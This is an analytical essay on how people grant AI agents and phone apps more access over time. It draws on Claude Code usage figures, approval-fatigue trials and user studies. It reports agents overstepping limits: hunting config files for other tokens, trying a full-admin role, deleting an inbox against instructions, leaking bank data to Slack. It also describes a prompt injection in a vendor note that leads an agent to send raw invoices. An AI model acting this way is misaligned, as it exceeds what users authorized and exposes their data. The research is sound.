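The developers who delayed upgrading seem to have been right about permissions, at least. When they upgraded their apps, users were less likely to grant the unnecessary permissions and gave the apps lower ratings, Mayya told the University of Maryland's Smith Brain Trust (2019). The lower ratings led to fewer downloads. The loss of access fits the view that people had accepted those permissions only because they came with the app. But apps that upgrade late may also be worse in other ways, which would lower their ratings under any permission system.

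All this counts against the simple worry that staged requests always obtain more than a full request would. On the second comparison, phone users mostly accepted the whole package when a single tap was enough and refusing meant doing without the app. That casts doubt on the Model Context Protocol's warning that users decline consent screens listing too many scopes. Some will, but a long list won't put many people off if nobody reads it.

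The sign-up experiments at a digital bank had the opposite result, as people gave more information over several short pages than on one long one. This may be because long forms are tedious to fill in, whereas accepting 20 permissions on the old Android list took no more effort than accepting two. An AI agent could resemble either case. If users must sign in to each account separately, a request for everything at once will be tedious, and they may abandon it halfway. The old Android list is a better comparison when one button grants access to everything in an account the user has already connected.

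The comparison can't show that staging itself reduced access. When Android moved requests from installation to use, it also began letting users answer each one separately, and being able to refuse a request without losing the app may explain most of the reduction. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a third system that lists permissions at installation with a separate switch for each. The studies also cover different people, apps and years. Android users in 2017 had read more about privacy scandals than those in 2011, and may have become warier under any system.

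The field studies also do not rule out a foot-in-the-door effect among the staged requests. The 84% grant rate averages first, second and later requests, so earlier grants may have raised agreement to later ones. The first comparison requires people who received only the last request an app would make, and these studies included no such people.

### Location in two steps

Android and iOS now both separate a smaller request for location access from a larger one. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (2026) lists one-time permissions and permissions that are valid only while the app is in use among the milestones in Android's development. On phones with Android 11 or later, an up-to-date app must first request access to the user's location only while the app is in use. The user can allow this, allow it once or refuse. To get background access as well, the app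 must ask again, and the user must go to a settings page and choose "Allow all the time". If the app requests both together, Android ignores the request.

On an iPhone, the first dialog likewise offers access to the user's location once or while using the app. If she chooses "while using the app" and the app then uses her location in the background, iOS may later ask whether to allow access all the time, sometimes with a map of where the app has tracked her.

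The sequence meets several conditions that favor a foot-in-the-door effect. The second request extends the first, often comes days later, and reaches only people who have already agreed to something. Yet Google and Apple introduced the sequence to protect privacy, on the reasonable view that people can judge constant tracking better once they know what the app does.

Bonné and colleagues collected their data before this split, so their results can't show how many people grant the second request. The most useful figure would be the share of people who ended up allowing constant access, out of everyone who received the first request, including those who refused it.

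Researchers could compare that share with results from Android 10, which was released a year before the two-step rule and let the first dialog include "Allow all the time" alongside "Allow only while using the app". With records from the same apps on both versions, they could check whether more people granted constant access when the app could request it at once or when it had to ask again later. Android 11 also made people go to the settings page to grant constant access, and this extra work would complicate the comparison. If constant access became more common anyway, that would be good evidence that the smaller grant had helped to obtain the larger one.

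## Usage records and incidents from deployed AI agents

A company that runs an AI agent can track how the permissions its users grant change over time. Researchers studying phone permissions mostly had to infer such changes from app manifests and surveys. Anthropic has published figures of this kind for Claude Code. Users approve almost every action the agent asks about, and experienced users turn off approval about twice as often as new ones. Staged requests may have contributed to this, but the figures have several other possible explanations.

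### Sessions without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Most of these sessions probably also had no classifier checking the agent's actions, because Anthropic had not yet released auto mode.

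Anthropic thinks the gradual rise reflects growing trust in the agent, and usage records from its own staff partly support this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent really was improving, users had good reason to check it less.

But the people with 750 sessions may have been different from the start. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study came out five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Suppose these heavy users skip approval in 40% of sessions from their first day and everyone else does so in 18%. If heavy users account for a tenth of the early sessions, the early average is about 20%. The average then rises to 40% as the others drop out or fall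 behind, even though no one's behavior has changed. Following the same people from their first session to their 750th would show how much of the increase comes from this difference between users.

Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may simply have been changing that setting to suit their preferences. A programmer who would have accepted full automation on the first day, but took three weeks to find the setting, would look in the data like someone whose trust grew slowly.

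The agent's longest stretches of work without human intervention also grew. Anthropic measured turns, which start when the agent begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The longest turns then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suspects this was partly because of the new users and a return from holiday projects to ordinary work. These measures of autonomy can therefore change with who uses an agent and what they use it for.

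This evidence doesn't settle either of the two comparisons. In the study, no group of new users was offered full automation to see how many would refuse it, and no one was shown a list of everything their agent would eventually be able to do.

### When the agent asks for access

Claude Code sometimes stops mid-task to ask the user for input. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 completed turns, 12% of these stops were to request missing credentials, tokens or access, and 11% were to get approval before acting. The most common reason (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches.

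The requests for access resemble the one Ruth received in April, when her assistant needed access to her inbox to find an address. Anthropic doesn't report how often users agreed to these requests, or whether those who had granted access before were more likely to agree again. Even if they were, that by itself wouldn't show that the first grant led to the later ones, since people who have already said yes are probably more willing in general.

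Agents also don't always ask before trying to get more access. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, an agent ran into an authentication error and searched configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account. According to Anthropic, auto mode blocked that attempt. Counting only the requests that users see would miss attempts like these.

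### Approvals and standing rules

Anthropic published further figures in August 2026 to explain why it was making auto mode the default in Claude Code. It had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly, and the percentages need some unpacking because they count different things:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Approval prompts that users accepted | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users rejected | 39% |
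| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with permissions bypassed | 25% |

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. That may well be true, but Anthropic also says that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If 97% of the commands were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97% of them. A separate trial with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

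Anthropic had earlier reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. If both figures count the same thing, the share that users refused fell from 7% to 3%. Approval fatigue or a more reliable agent could explain the drop. The people who refused most often may also have moved to auto mode, which would lower the refusal rate among those who still saw prompts.

Developers get enough permission prompts to tire them. The August report describes developers making dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, and Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it, according to a separate analysis by Anthropic. Gusto, an Anthropic customer, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward bypassing permission checks entirely.

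Standing rules are a more direct sign of growing access because they stay in force. In June 2026, 49.5% of users had written a rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command, while another 43% have rules for programs such as Python that amount to nearly the same thing. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all users, which would mean that almost everyone with a rule had removed most of the limits on the agent, or only of users with rules, which would mean that about a quarter of all users had.

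The growth may be less alarming than it looks. A person counts toward the share from their first rule onward, so the share can rise simply because people have had more time to write one. Measuring permission creep would require knowing how many rules each person has, how broad they are, and how many still serve a purpose.

The 62% has the same problem. It also combines people who saved permission to run one harmless command with people who turned off nearly every check. The 25% counts sessions, so it gives frequent users more weight. Some of those sessions ran in virtual machines or containers, where bypassing permissions is much less risky than on a laptop full of private files. Anthropic recommends that people who bypass permissions do so in these environments.

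Programmers who write their own rules aren't answering a request from the agent, and neither were the OpenAI staff who wrote broad rules for Python. The 49.5% is therefore little evidence of a foot-in-the-door effect. The 62% could partly reflect such an effect, because some of those users accepted an on-screen offer.

The broad rules that auto mode suspends apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode. A programmer might have written a rule in the spring that lets the agent run any Python command, and used auto mode since. If they switch back to manual approval to be more careful, the agent can run those commands without asking.

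On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. This will make future records harder to interpret. When manual approval was the default, users got sessions without prompts only if they chose them, but now many people will get them by default.

### Rejecting a plan, approving its steps

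People who accept 97% of individual actions reject 39% of plans. This is the closest data in the logs to the second comparison, because a plan shows a whole piece of work and an approval prompt shows one step. If people refuse work as a whole that they would approve in steps, they could also refuse access all at once that they would grant gradually.

The difference between a 3% refusal rate per step and a 39% rejection rate per plan is smaller than it looks, because one task can involve many prompts. Suppose a task produces 16 prompts and a user has an independent 97% chance of accepting each. The user will accept all 16 about 61% of the time, which matches the rate at which users accept plans. Real refusals probably cluster among certain users and commands, so more than 61% of such tasks would finish without a refusal. Still, the two rates could come from people who are equally demanding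 in both cases.

Users may also reject a plan because they want changes to it. Someone who tells the agent to use a different database has rejected its plan but hasn't refused to let it work. When users refuse a command, they are usually deciding whether the agent may do something at all, whereas a plan has many more details to disagree with, most of which have nothing to do with access.

Plans and permission prompts also differ in stakes and timing. A bad plan can waste an afternoon, so it is worth reading carefully, while a prompt to run the tests for the tenth time needs little scrutiny. The user sees the plan before the work starts and the prompts while she is waiting for it to finish. People who ask for a plan have often chosen to review the work in advance, perhaps because the task is difficult.

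Anthropic could search its existing records for users who rejected a plan, didn't ask for a new one, and then approved the same commands one at a time. If this happened often, it would be evidence that breaking work into steps gets people to accept things they have just refused. Experimenters could go further by showing some users a plan and others only its steps, with separate buttons for "change this" and "don't do this".

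### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic reports that people with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. It interprets this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have moved from approving every action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic therefore advises regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, which it says would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

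The point about the 97% is fair, since a programmer who lets the agent edit files freely and then reads all its changes may supervise it better than one who presses "yes" a hundred times. But the rise in interruptions is weaker evidence of supervision than it appears. A user who has switched prompts off has to interrupt the agent to stop an action she could previously have refused at a prompt, so interruptions would go up even if she were paying no more attention than before.

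Experienced users may also set longer tasks, giving them more time to interrupt each turn. If their turns last about twice as long, they interrupt no more often per minute of work. Anthropic suggests that harder tasks may account for some of the increase. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* summarizes the finding differently, saying experienced users "don't intervene much more often" despite granting agents more freedom.

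Users' reasons for interrupting an agent matter more than the number of interruptions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Other users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed their requirements. Some of the corrections may have stopped the agent from going beyond its task, but none of these five common reasons is chiefly about access or danger.

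Approving each action doesn't guarantee safety either. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed it to use their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. However, users chose their own modes, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged, so these rates don't measure the risk of an ordinary session.

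Supervising an agent by interrupting it works best when mistakes are easy to find and undo. Software developers can test and review code before release, as Anthropic points out, but the owner of an inbox may have no chance to check an agent's actions before they take effect.

### Summer Yue's two inboxes

In February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, deleted email from the inbox of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reconstructs the incident from her posts. Yue had used the agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before using it on her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

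Yue had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her email without waiting. She told it to stop, but she couldn't halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was using. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and her instruction to wait seems to have dropped out of the agent's working memory as the mail filled it. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the British accountancy body ICAEW, quotes her post about telling an agent to "confirm before acting" and watching it "speedrun" the deletion of her inbox.

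Yue widened the agent's access the way security experts advise, starting with something that didn't matter. She presumably would have refused to give it her real inbox on the first day, but weeks of good behavior changed her mind. Nothing suggests that she was tired of permission prompts or wanted to be consistent. The trouble was that the test differed from the real job in size.

Her instruction also left the agent's permissions unchanged. If the agent had only had permission to read mail, it could not have deleted anything, even if it had lost her instruction.

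In a benchmark from October 2026, researchers from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon gave agents 286 everyday tasks in which they could go beyond what the user had authorized. The agents did so in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, SmarterArticles reports. The researchers built the tasks around tempting situations, so this isn't how often agents overreach in ordinary use. But across 24 combinations of model, settings and software, how well an agent completed its tasks did not correlate with how often it overreached. A user who gives an agent more access because it has done many tasks well may therefore have little evidence that it will stay within its limits.

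### Shane Mac's bank report

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an AI agent to send him a monthly report on his personal finances. Mac let the agent read his bank accounts but not move money, and told it to report to nobody else. He expected the results in a group chat with his agents, called "My Personal Exec Team". Instead, the agent posted the first report to a channel called "Exec-team" in his company's Slack. The report included his balance, his savings and his biggest expenses.

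*Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) reports that Mac had connected Slack to one of his other Grok Bots, and that all of his Bots shared the same connections. This sharing is part of the design. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026) explains that a user's Bots work on one computer in the cloud. Even if a user creates a new agent for a narrow purpose and gives it one cautious permission, it will start with access she granted earlier to a different agent.

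Here the combination problem from the four-permissions example had real consequences. Mac's sensible restriction on the bank permission protected his money, but a permission he had granted for something else made the harmful disclosure possible.

Such combinations are easy to miss because people connect accounts one at a time. In McAteer (2026), *OpenClaw Power, MacBook Simplicity*, a reviewer describes connecting a service to Grok Bot by finding it in a catalog, clicking it and signing in. The reviewer connected an account on X and then a customer-support system at work, each through its own sign-in. Each new connection can combine with all the earlier ones, but a sign-in page for Slack would not normally mention a bank account that is already connected.

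Mac would probably have hesitated over a single screen saying that his finance agent could read his bank accounts and post to his company's Slack, though he might still have approved it, trusting his instruction to keep the report private. After his head of product saw his bank balance, he finally looked at his agents' access as a whole and disconnected everything, including his calendars and payments. That decision doesn't show what he would have chosen at the start, because he made it after the leak.

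## Controlled studies of people approving agents' actions

An experiment could show what people like Shane Mac would agree to at the outset by making the same request to groups whose earlier interactions with the agent differed. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to receive an AI agent's requests in stages or all at once. But researchers have tested how people respond to an agent's requests after setting their own rules, after answering dozens of prompts, and with or without a record of the agent's earlier actions.

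### People who set their own rules blocked less

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people in the United States who don't work in software to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant tidied an inbox, arranged a trip to the airport and wrote up the travel plans. Of its 18 actions, 11 were part of the day's tasks and seven were overreach: it called the airport to confirm the flight, added $12 travel insurance, bought a $25 lounge pass, read bank transactions, read private messages, permanently deleted an old timesheet and posted publicly that the user was traveling.

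One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight of the actions, and participants decided on the other ten, which included all the overreach. The third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five routine actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

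| | Approved every action | AI review first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked 97 of 245 overreaching actions, the lowest share of the three groups. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that had to approve each action (95% confidence interval, 8 to 32 points). They blocked about 15 points less than the AI-review group, but that difference was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let the assistant do nearly all of its assigned work.

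Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left the decision for later, 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Of the 35 people, 16 chose "ask" for all four of their rules. Yan sees this as a gap between having a preference and committing to a rule, but "ask" is a sensible answer from someone who doesn't know what cases a rule will cover. The "never" rules blocked 11 actions that were part of the assigned tasks.

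### The people who never saw a prompt

The 66.8% approval rate exaggerates the difference between the groups because it leaves out refusals by people who chose "never" and so saw no prompts for those actions. The first group's 40.3% includes similar people.

Counting all 245 overreach actions corrects for this. The "never" rules blocked 31 of them and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 produced prompts, and participants approved 133. In total, 148 actions (60.4%) went ahead, compared with 40.3% under per-action approval. The gap shrinks from 26 points to 20.

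Selection also can't explain the whole difference in approval rates at the prompts. If the rule-setters had been as strict as the first group, they would have allowed about 99 of the 245 actions. Even if all 99 had come up at a prompt, the approval rate there would have been about 50%.

Yan decided which actions counted as overreach, and participants didn't always mind them. In the first group, 88% approved the call to the airport, as did everyone in the rule-setting group who was asked about it. Without that call, the approval rates at the prompt are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains.

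The rule-setters gave blanket permission in only 10 of 140 cases, yet approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions presented to them one at a time. A person can reasonably refuse a spending rule that covers every future purchase and still want a lounge pass, so this may not be a case of refusing a package and then accepting its parts, though it looks like one. Nobody in the study saw the seven actions listed together or was asked about the last one alone, so the study doesn't directly compare either approach with step-by-step approval.

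### Was the rule a first commitment?

Someone who sets spending to "ask" has accepted that the assistant can propose purchases, and may then find it inconsistent to turn one down. This would be a kind of foot-in-the-door effect. But writing rules might also make people feel they have already dealt with the danger, and so relax when a prompt appears. Participants reported feeling in control under all three systems, including the one that blocked the least.

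Yan's design can't separate these explanations. Before the simulated day, all three groups answered eight questions about what an assistant should do automatically, ask about or never do. So everyone had stated some preferences, and one group also set rules. The rule-setters also received fewer prompts than the first group, and a different mix of prompts from both other groups. To isolate the effect of setting a rule, the study would need another group that set rules but still received a prompt for every action.

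Participants' earlier answers also had only a weak influence on what they approved. The rule-setting group received 56 prompts for overreach that the participant had earlier said they would "never" allow, and approved 24 of them. Of the 35 people in the group, 17 did this at least once. They had since set the rule to "ask", so they weren't breaking their own rules, but people with a strong wish to be consistent would have refused more often.

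Another problem is that Yan did not assign all participants at random. After the first 100 submissions, Yan recruited more people for the rule-setting group only, to bring it closer in size to the others. These 19 people made up over half of the final group. They don't seem to have created the result, because the rule-setters in the original sample blocked 25 points less overreach than the first group.

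But the original sample contained only 16 rule-setters, against 34 and 44 in the other groups. If participants were equally likely to be assigned to each group, a group this small would occur well under 1% of the time. Yan analyzed only completed sessions, so the group may be small because some people quit when asked to set rules. If the more careful people quit, the rest would have approved more overreach even if setting rules had no effect.

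### After fifty prompts

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts each, while people who work with coding agents can face far more. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused to approve a dangerous command. Auto mode, which Anthropic tested on the same commands, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode let through. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

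The decline is evidence of approval fatigue. But about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session also approved it, so fatigue can't be the main reason people missed it. They may not have understood the command, or may have thought nothing could go badly wrong in a test environment. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the planted prompt. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

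The earlier prompts in the trial were ordinary ones from a coding session and didn't build up to the dangerous one, so the trial doesn't show a foot-in-the-door effect. A long run of approvals might also make people want to be consistent, but this design couldn't distinguish that from boredom. A follow-up could give half of the testers 50 prompts requesting similar levels of access and the other half 50 prompts requesting gradually more, then insert the same dangerous command in both groups' sessions.

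In Yan's study, people asked to approve each action refused about 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% for the testers. The two results are hard to compare, but the wording of the prompts may account for part of the difference. Yan's participants read plain descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", while the testers had to judge a command. Yan's participants also had a reason to keep reading, because seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day were overreach. Anthropic's test, which had a single planted command, is closer to real use in that respect.

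### What the agent is asking for

Willingness to grant access also depends on what the request is about. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, 203 people in the United States trained an imaginary personal assistant by responding to 20 scenarios in which it requested access to their data. For each kind of data, they could allow or refuse access, either just that time or permanently.

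Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of decisions about entertainment and 22.2% of decisions about finance. They chose "never share" in 2.9% of entertainment decisions and 16.9% of finance decisions. Preferences also varied within a domain. For travel, participants chose "always share" 43.9% of the time for calendar data but 17.8% of the time for data from a cloud drive, because the drive held documents such as passport scans.

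These differences make it harder to find a foot-in-the-door effect in an agent's logs. Ruth's assistant asked for her calendar first and her payment card last, and people generally protect their money more than their appointments. Agreement could therefore fall over a series of requests even if each "yes" made the next one more likely.

In five of the 20 scenarios, the researchers added data that the task didn't need. In those five, 25.6% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 17.2% in the other 15. This difference may be partly because participants had fewer chances to choose any given answer in five scenarios than in 15. But more participants also chose "never share" at least once in the five scenarios (78.8% compared with 68.0%), despite having fewer chances to do so, which is better evidence that people noticed the unnecessary data.

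People were reacting to the faulty request itself, so the comparison doesn't show whether a mistake would also make them trust the assistant less when it next makes a reasonable request.

Participants shared a piece of data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly saw that it was unnecessary. An agent that convinces its user that it needs access may therefore not have to make a smaller request first.

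The same researchers built a model to predict each person's decisions. It was right 66.9% of the time without any record of the person's earlier answers. Adding their answers from one to four earlier scenarios raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. People who share once are evidently more likely to share again, but stable differences in people's willingness to share would produce this pattern even if no answer influenced the next.

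People seem particularly sensitive to whether an agent prepares an action or carries it out. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, including finding a payment deadline, planning a schedule, and writing and sending an email to a professor. On a five-point scale, the email task received the lowest trust rating (3.10), while the wish to be asked first reached 4.65. Students regretted letting the agent act without showing them the action first, even when they rated the result as successful. Ruth let her assistant move from preparing to acting when she allowed it to send replies without review. Only one of the five tasks involved sending anything, so the students may have disliked something else about that task.

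### Where in a task to ask

If people stop reading after dozens of prompts, one remedy is to ask less often and at better moments. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Should Users Check?* with 48 people who supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person tried one system that let them check the work only at the end and another that also paused for checks along the way.

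The timing of the pauses came from a mathematical model that compared the time needed for a check with the time the user could expect to lose if an error went unnoticed. That lost time included finding the first wrong step and having the agent redo everything after it. In the shopping task, for example, each of the eight steps had an 87.5% chance of success, so the agent would complete all eight correctly only about 34% of the time. Redoing a step took 20 seconds, so it was worth stopping to check before errors accumulated.

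The intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229. They reduced it by about 29% when the error came early in the task and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having the checks.

The experiment concerned mistakes in the agent's work, not grants of access, so it doesn't address either comparison. It does suggest that people will welcome interruptions that help them. But six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the checks were unusually likely to be useful. The model also assumes that the agent can redo any step it gets wrong, which is true of filling a shopping cart but not of sending an email. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should require checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

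Under this approach, an agent that performed well would pause less and less often. It would gradually gain more freedom to act without asking the user for it. If the growing confidence came from easy steps, the agent could have less supervision just as it started harder ones.

### Showing the earlier steps

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, came closest to testing what happens when people see a whole sequence of actions instead of only the last one. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hostile instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

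Hossain and colleagues assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four versions of the approval prompt, but don't say whether the assignment was random. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
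| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People approved far fewer unsafe actions when they could see what had led up to them. This fits the theory that a permission screen showing only the newest request hides dangers that come from combining requests. But the log appeared with the user's original instruction, and a reminder of that instruction might have been enough to reduce approvals. The difference between the last two versions could also be due to chance, since each version had only 20 users.

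The volunteers hadn't approved the agent's earlier steps themselves, so they had no prior agreement to be consistent with. A user who has just approved each previous step might find it harder to refuse the last one, even if she can see the full history.

### Narrow grants and broad ones

In an experiment reported in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 16 people used two permission systems and granted lasting access more often when it was narrower. One system offered "Always Allow" for an entire tool, and participants chose that option in 13.3% of decisions. The other offered it within a boundary, such as a single folder, and asked again if the agent went outside it. Participants chose the lasting option in 46.3% of decisions with that system.

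There is a similar difference for ordinary apps. In one scenario in *OAuthHub* (2026), 42.5% of participants said they were unlikely to grant an app the usual broad access to an account, compared with 12.0% who said the same about a restricted version.

If people refuse broad access but accept narrow access, a series of narrow grants could add up to what they refused. The experiment with 16 people doesn't show that this happened, because its published results don't compare how much access participants had granted by the end. Many permissions for single folders may amount to less than a few permissions for whole tools. The narrower system also prompts users each time the agent reaches a boundary, which gives them a chance to stop.

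All these experiments were short, whereas the foot-in-the-door effect seems most likely when weeks pass between requests. As participants in *DoubleAgents* (2025) kept using an AI system, their comfort with letting it draft their emails rose from about 5.7 to nearly 6.8 on a seven-point scale. They said its behavior had become more predictable, which fits justified learning, but they hadn't faced a series of increasingly large requests for access. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) calls for longer studies of whether people keep the same limits after an agent has served them well.

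Researchers could cheaply adapt Yan's simulated day to test the second comparison. One group would see all seven overreach actions on a single screen in the morning and answer each separately, while another group would see them one at a time through the day.

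## Surveys, access reviews and limits on accumulated access

Researchers can also check whether people have granted too much access by asking what they would refuse, or by showing them everything a program can do and seeing what they take back. In two such reviews, many people wanted to remove access they had granted. Some objected to the access itself, while others had stopped using the app.

### What programmers would never grant

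The survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* asked software practitioners which permissions they would never give an AI agent. These are the answers of the 107 people who reached the questions on permissions:

| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Root access (full control of the computer) | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

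In Claude Code's usage records, about half of users had a standing rule for shell commands. Comparing that with these figures can't show that agents have led people past their own limits, because the two sources cover different people. Even if they covered the same people, the groups of 56.1% and 49.5% would have to overlap by only 5.6 percentage points, so nearly all the rules could belong to programmers who never ruled out root access. A rule for shell commands also doesn't usually provide root access, so even the people in both groups may have kept to their limits.

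The researchers also asked their questions without giving respondents a task. A programmer loses little by saying that an agent will never see her email, because a coding agent can usually work without it. But when Ruth's assistant asked for access to her inbox, she wanted an address that was in it. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, Reddit and social media, which may have attracted people with strong views about permissions. They also excluded eight people who had not noticed agents asking for permission and who may have been among the least cautious.

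Researchers can show that someone has passed her own limit only if they know what she said beforehand and what she did later. Yan's simulated day recorded both, and some participants approved actions they had earlier said they would never allow. A product could make the same check by asking new users to name their limits and reminding them when a later request would cross one. Some users would still change their minds for good reasons, as Ruth may have done after three months with her assistant.

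The "never" answers are most relevant to the first comparison, which is whether people would refuse the last step if it came alone. Participants judged each permission separately, so the answers don't show how many would refuse a whole package.

A third of the participants (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. The researchers think the true share is probably higher, because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but said the requests were all similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. Some of this decline in care may be justified, since 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable.

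The researchers warn companies not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. The warning matters most for permission systems that learn from a user's past answers, because they could turn weeks of approvals given out of fatigue into a standing rule the user never chose.

### Companies that meant to set limits later

Organizations have also given agents more freedom. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said AI in their organizations now decides and acts where a person would have had to sign off a year earlier. Some respondents may have said yes because of a single agent in one department, and AI models improved a good deal during that year, so the figure doesn't show that the new freedom was a mistake.

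However, many of these organizations would struggle to review what their agents can do. Although 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter had found an agent connecting to a system without security approval in the past year, and similar shares had found one accessing data it shouldn't have or starting an unapproved action.

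Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only a quarter named explicitly defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that permissions for a new agent are hard to define, and nobody wants to disrupt a workflow that has become useful. He said organizations therefore plan to restrict the agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells software for containing security breaches, so it benefits when customers worry about this.

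If Nandakumara is right, companies can end up giving agents too much access by following the opposite order from Ruth's, starting with broad permissions and never narrowing them. Setting a date to review the agent's access might help here, but better control over the order of requests wouldn't.

### What people do when they see what they have granted

Almuhimedi, Schaub and colleagues (2015), in *Your Location has been Shared 5,398 Times!*, studied 23 Android users on their own phones for 22 days. For the first week, the researchers only recorded what the apps did. In the second week, they gave participants AppOps, a permission manager that could switch off individual permissions. For the last eight days, they also sent each participant a daily message about an app's use of location, contacts, calendar or call logs. A typical message gave the number of apps that had used the phone's location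 and how many times they had done so, with buttons to change the settings, see more details or keep sharing.

In the second week, 22 of the 23 participants opened the manager and 15 switched off a total of 272 permissions. Most of this activity came in the first three days. It picked up again when the daily messages began, and 16 people switched off another 122 permissions, 95 of them within ten minutes of responding to a message. The study had no group that kept the manager without receiving messages, but use of the manager had fallen so far before they began that the messages probably caused most of the change.

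All eight participants the researchers interviewed said the number of times apps had used their data caught their attention, though the researchers didn't count how many people were surprised. One participant, whose message gave a figure of 4,182, said, "It felt like I'm being followed by my own phone."

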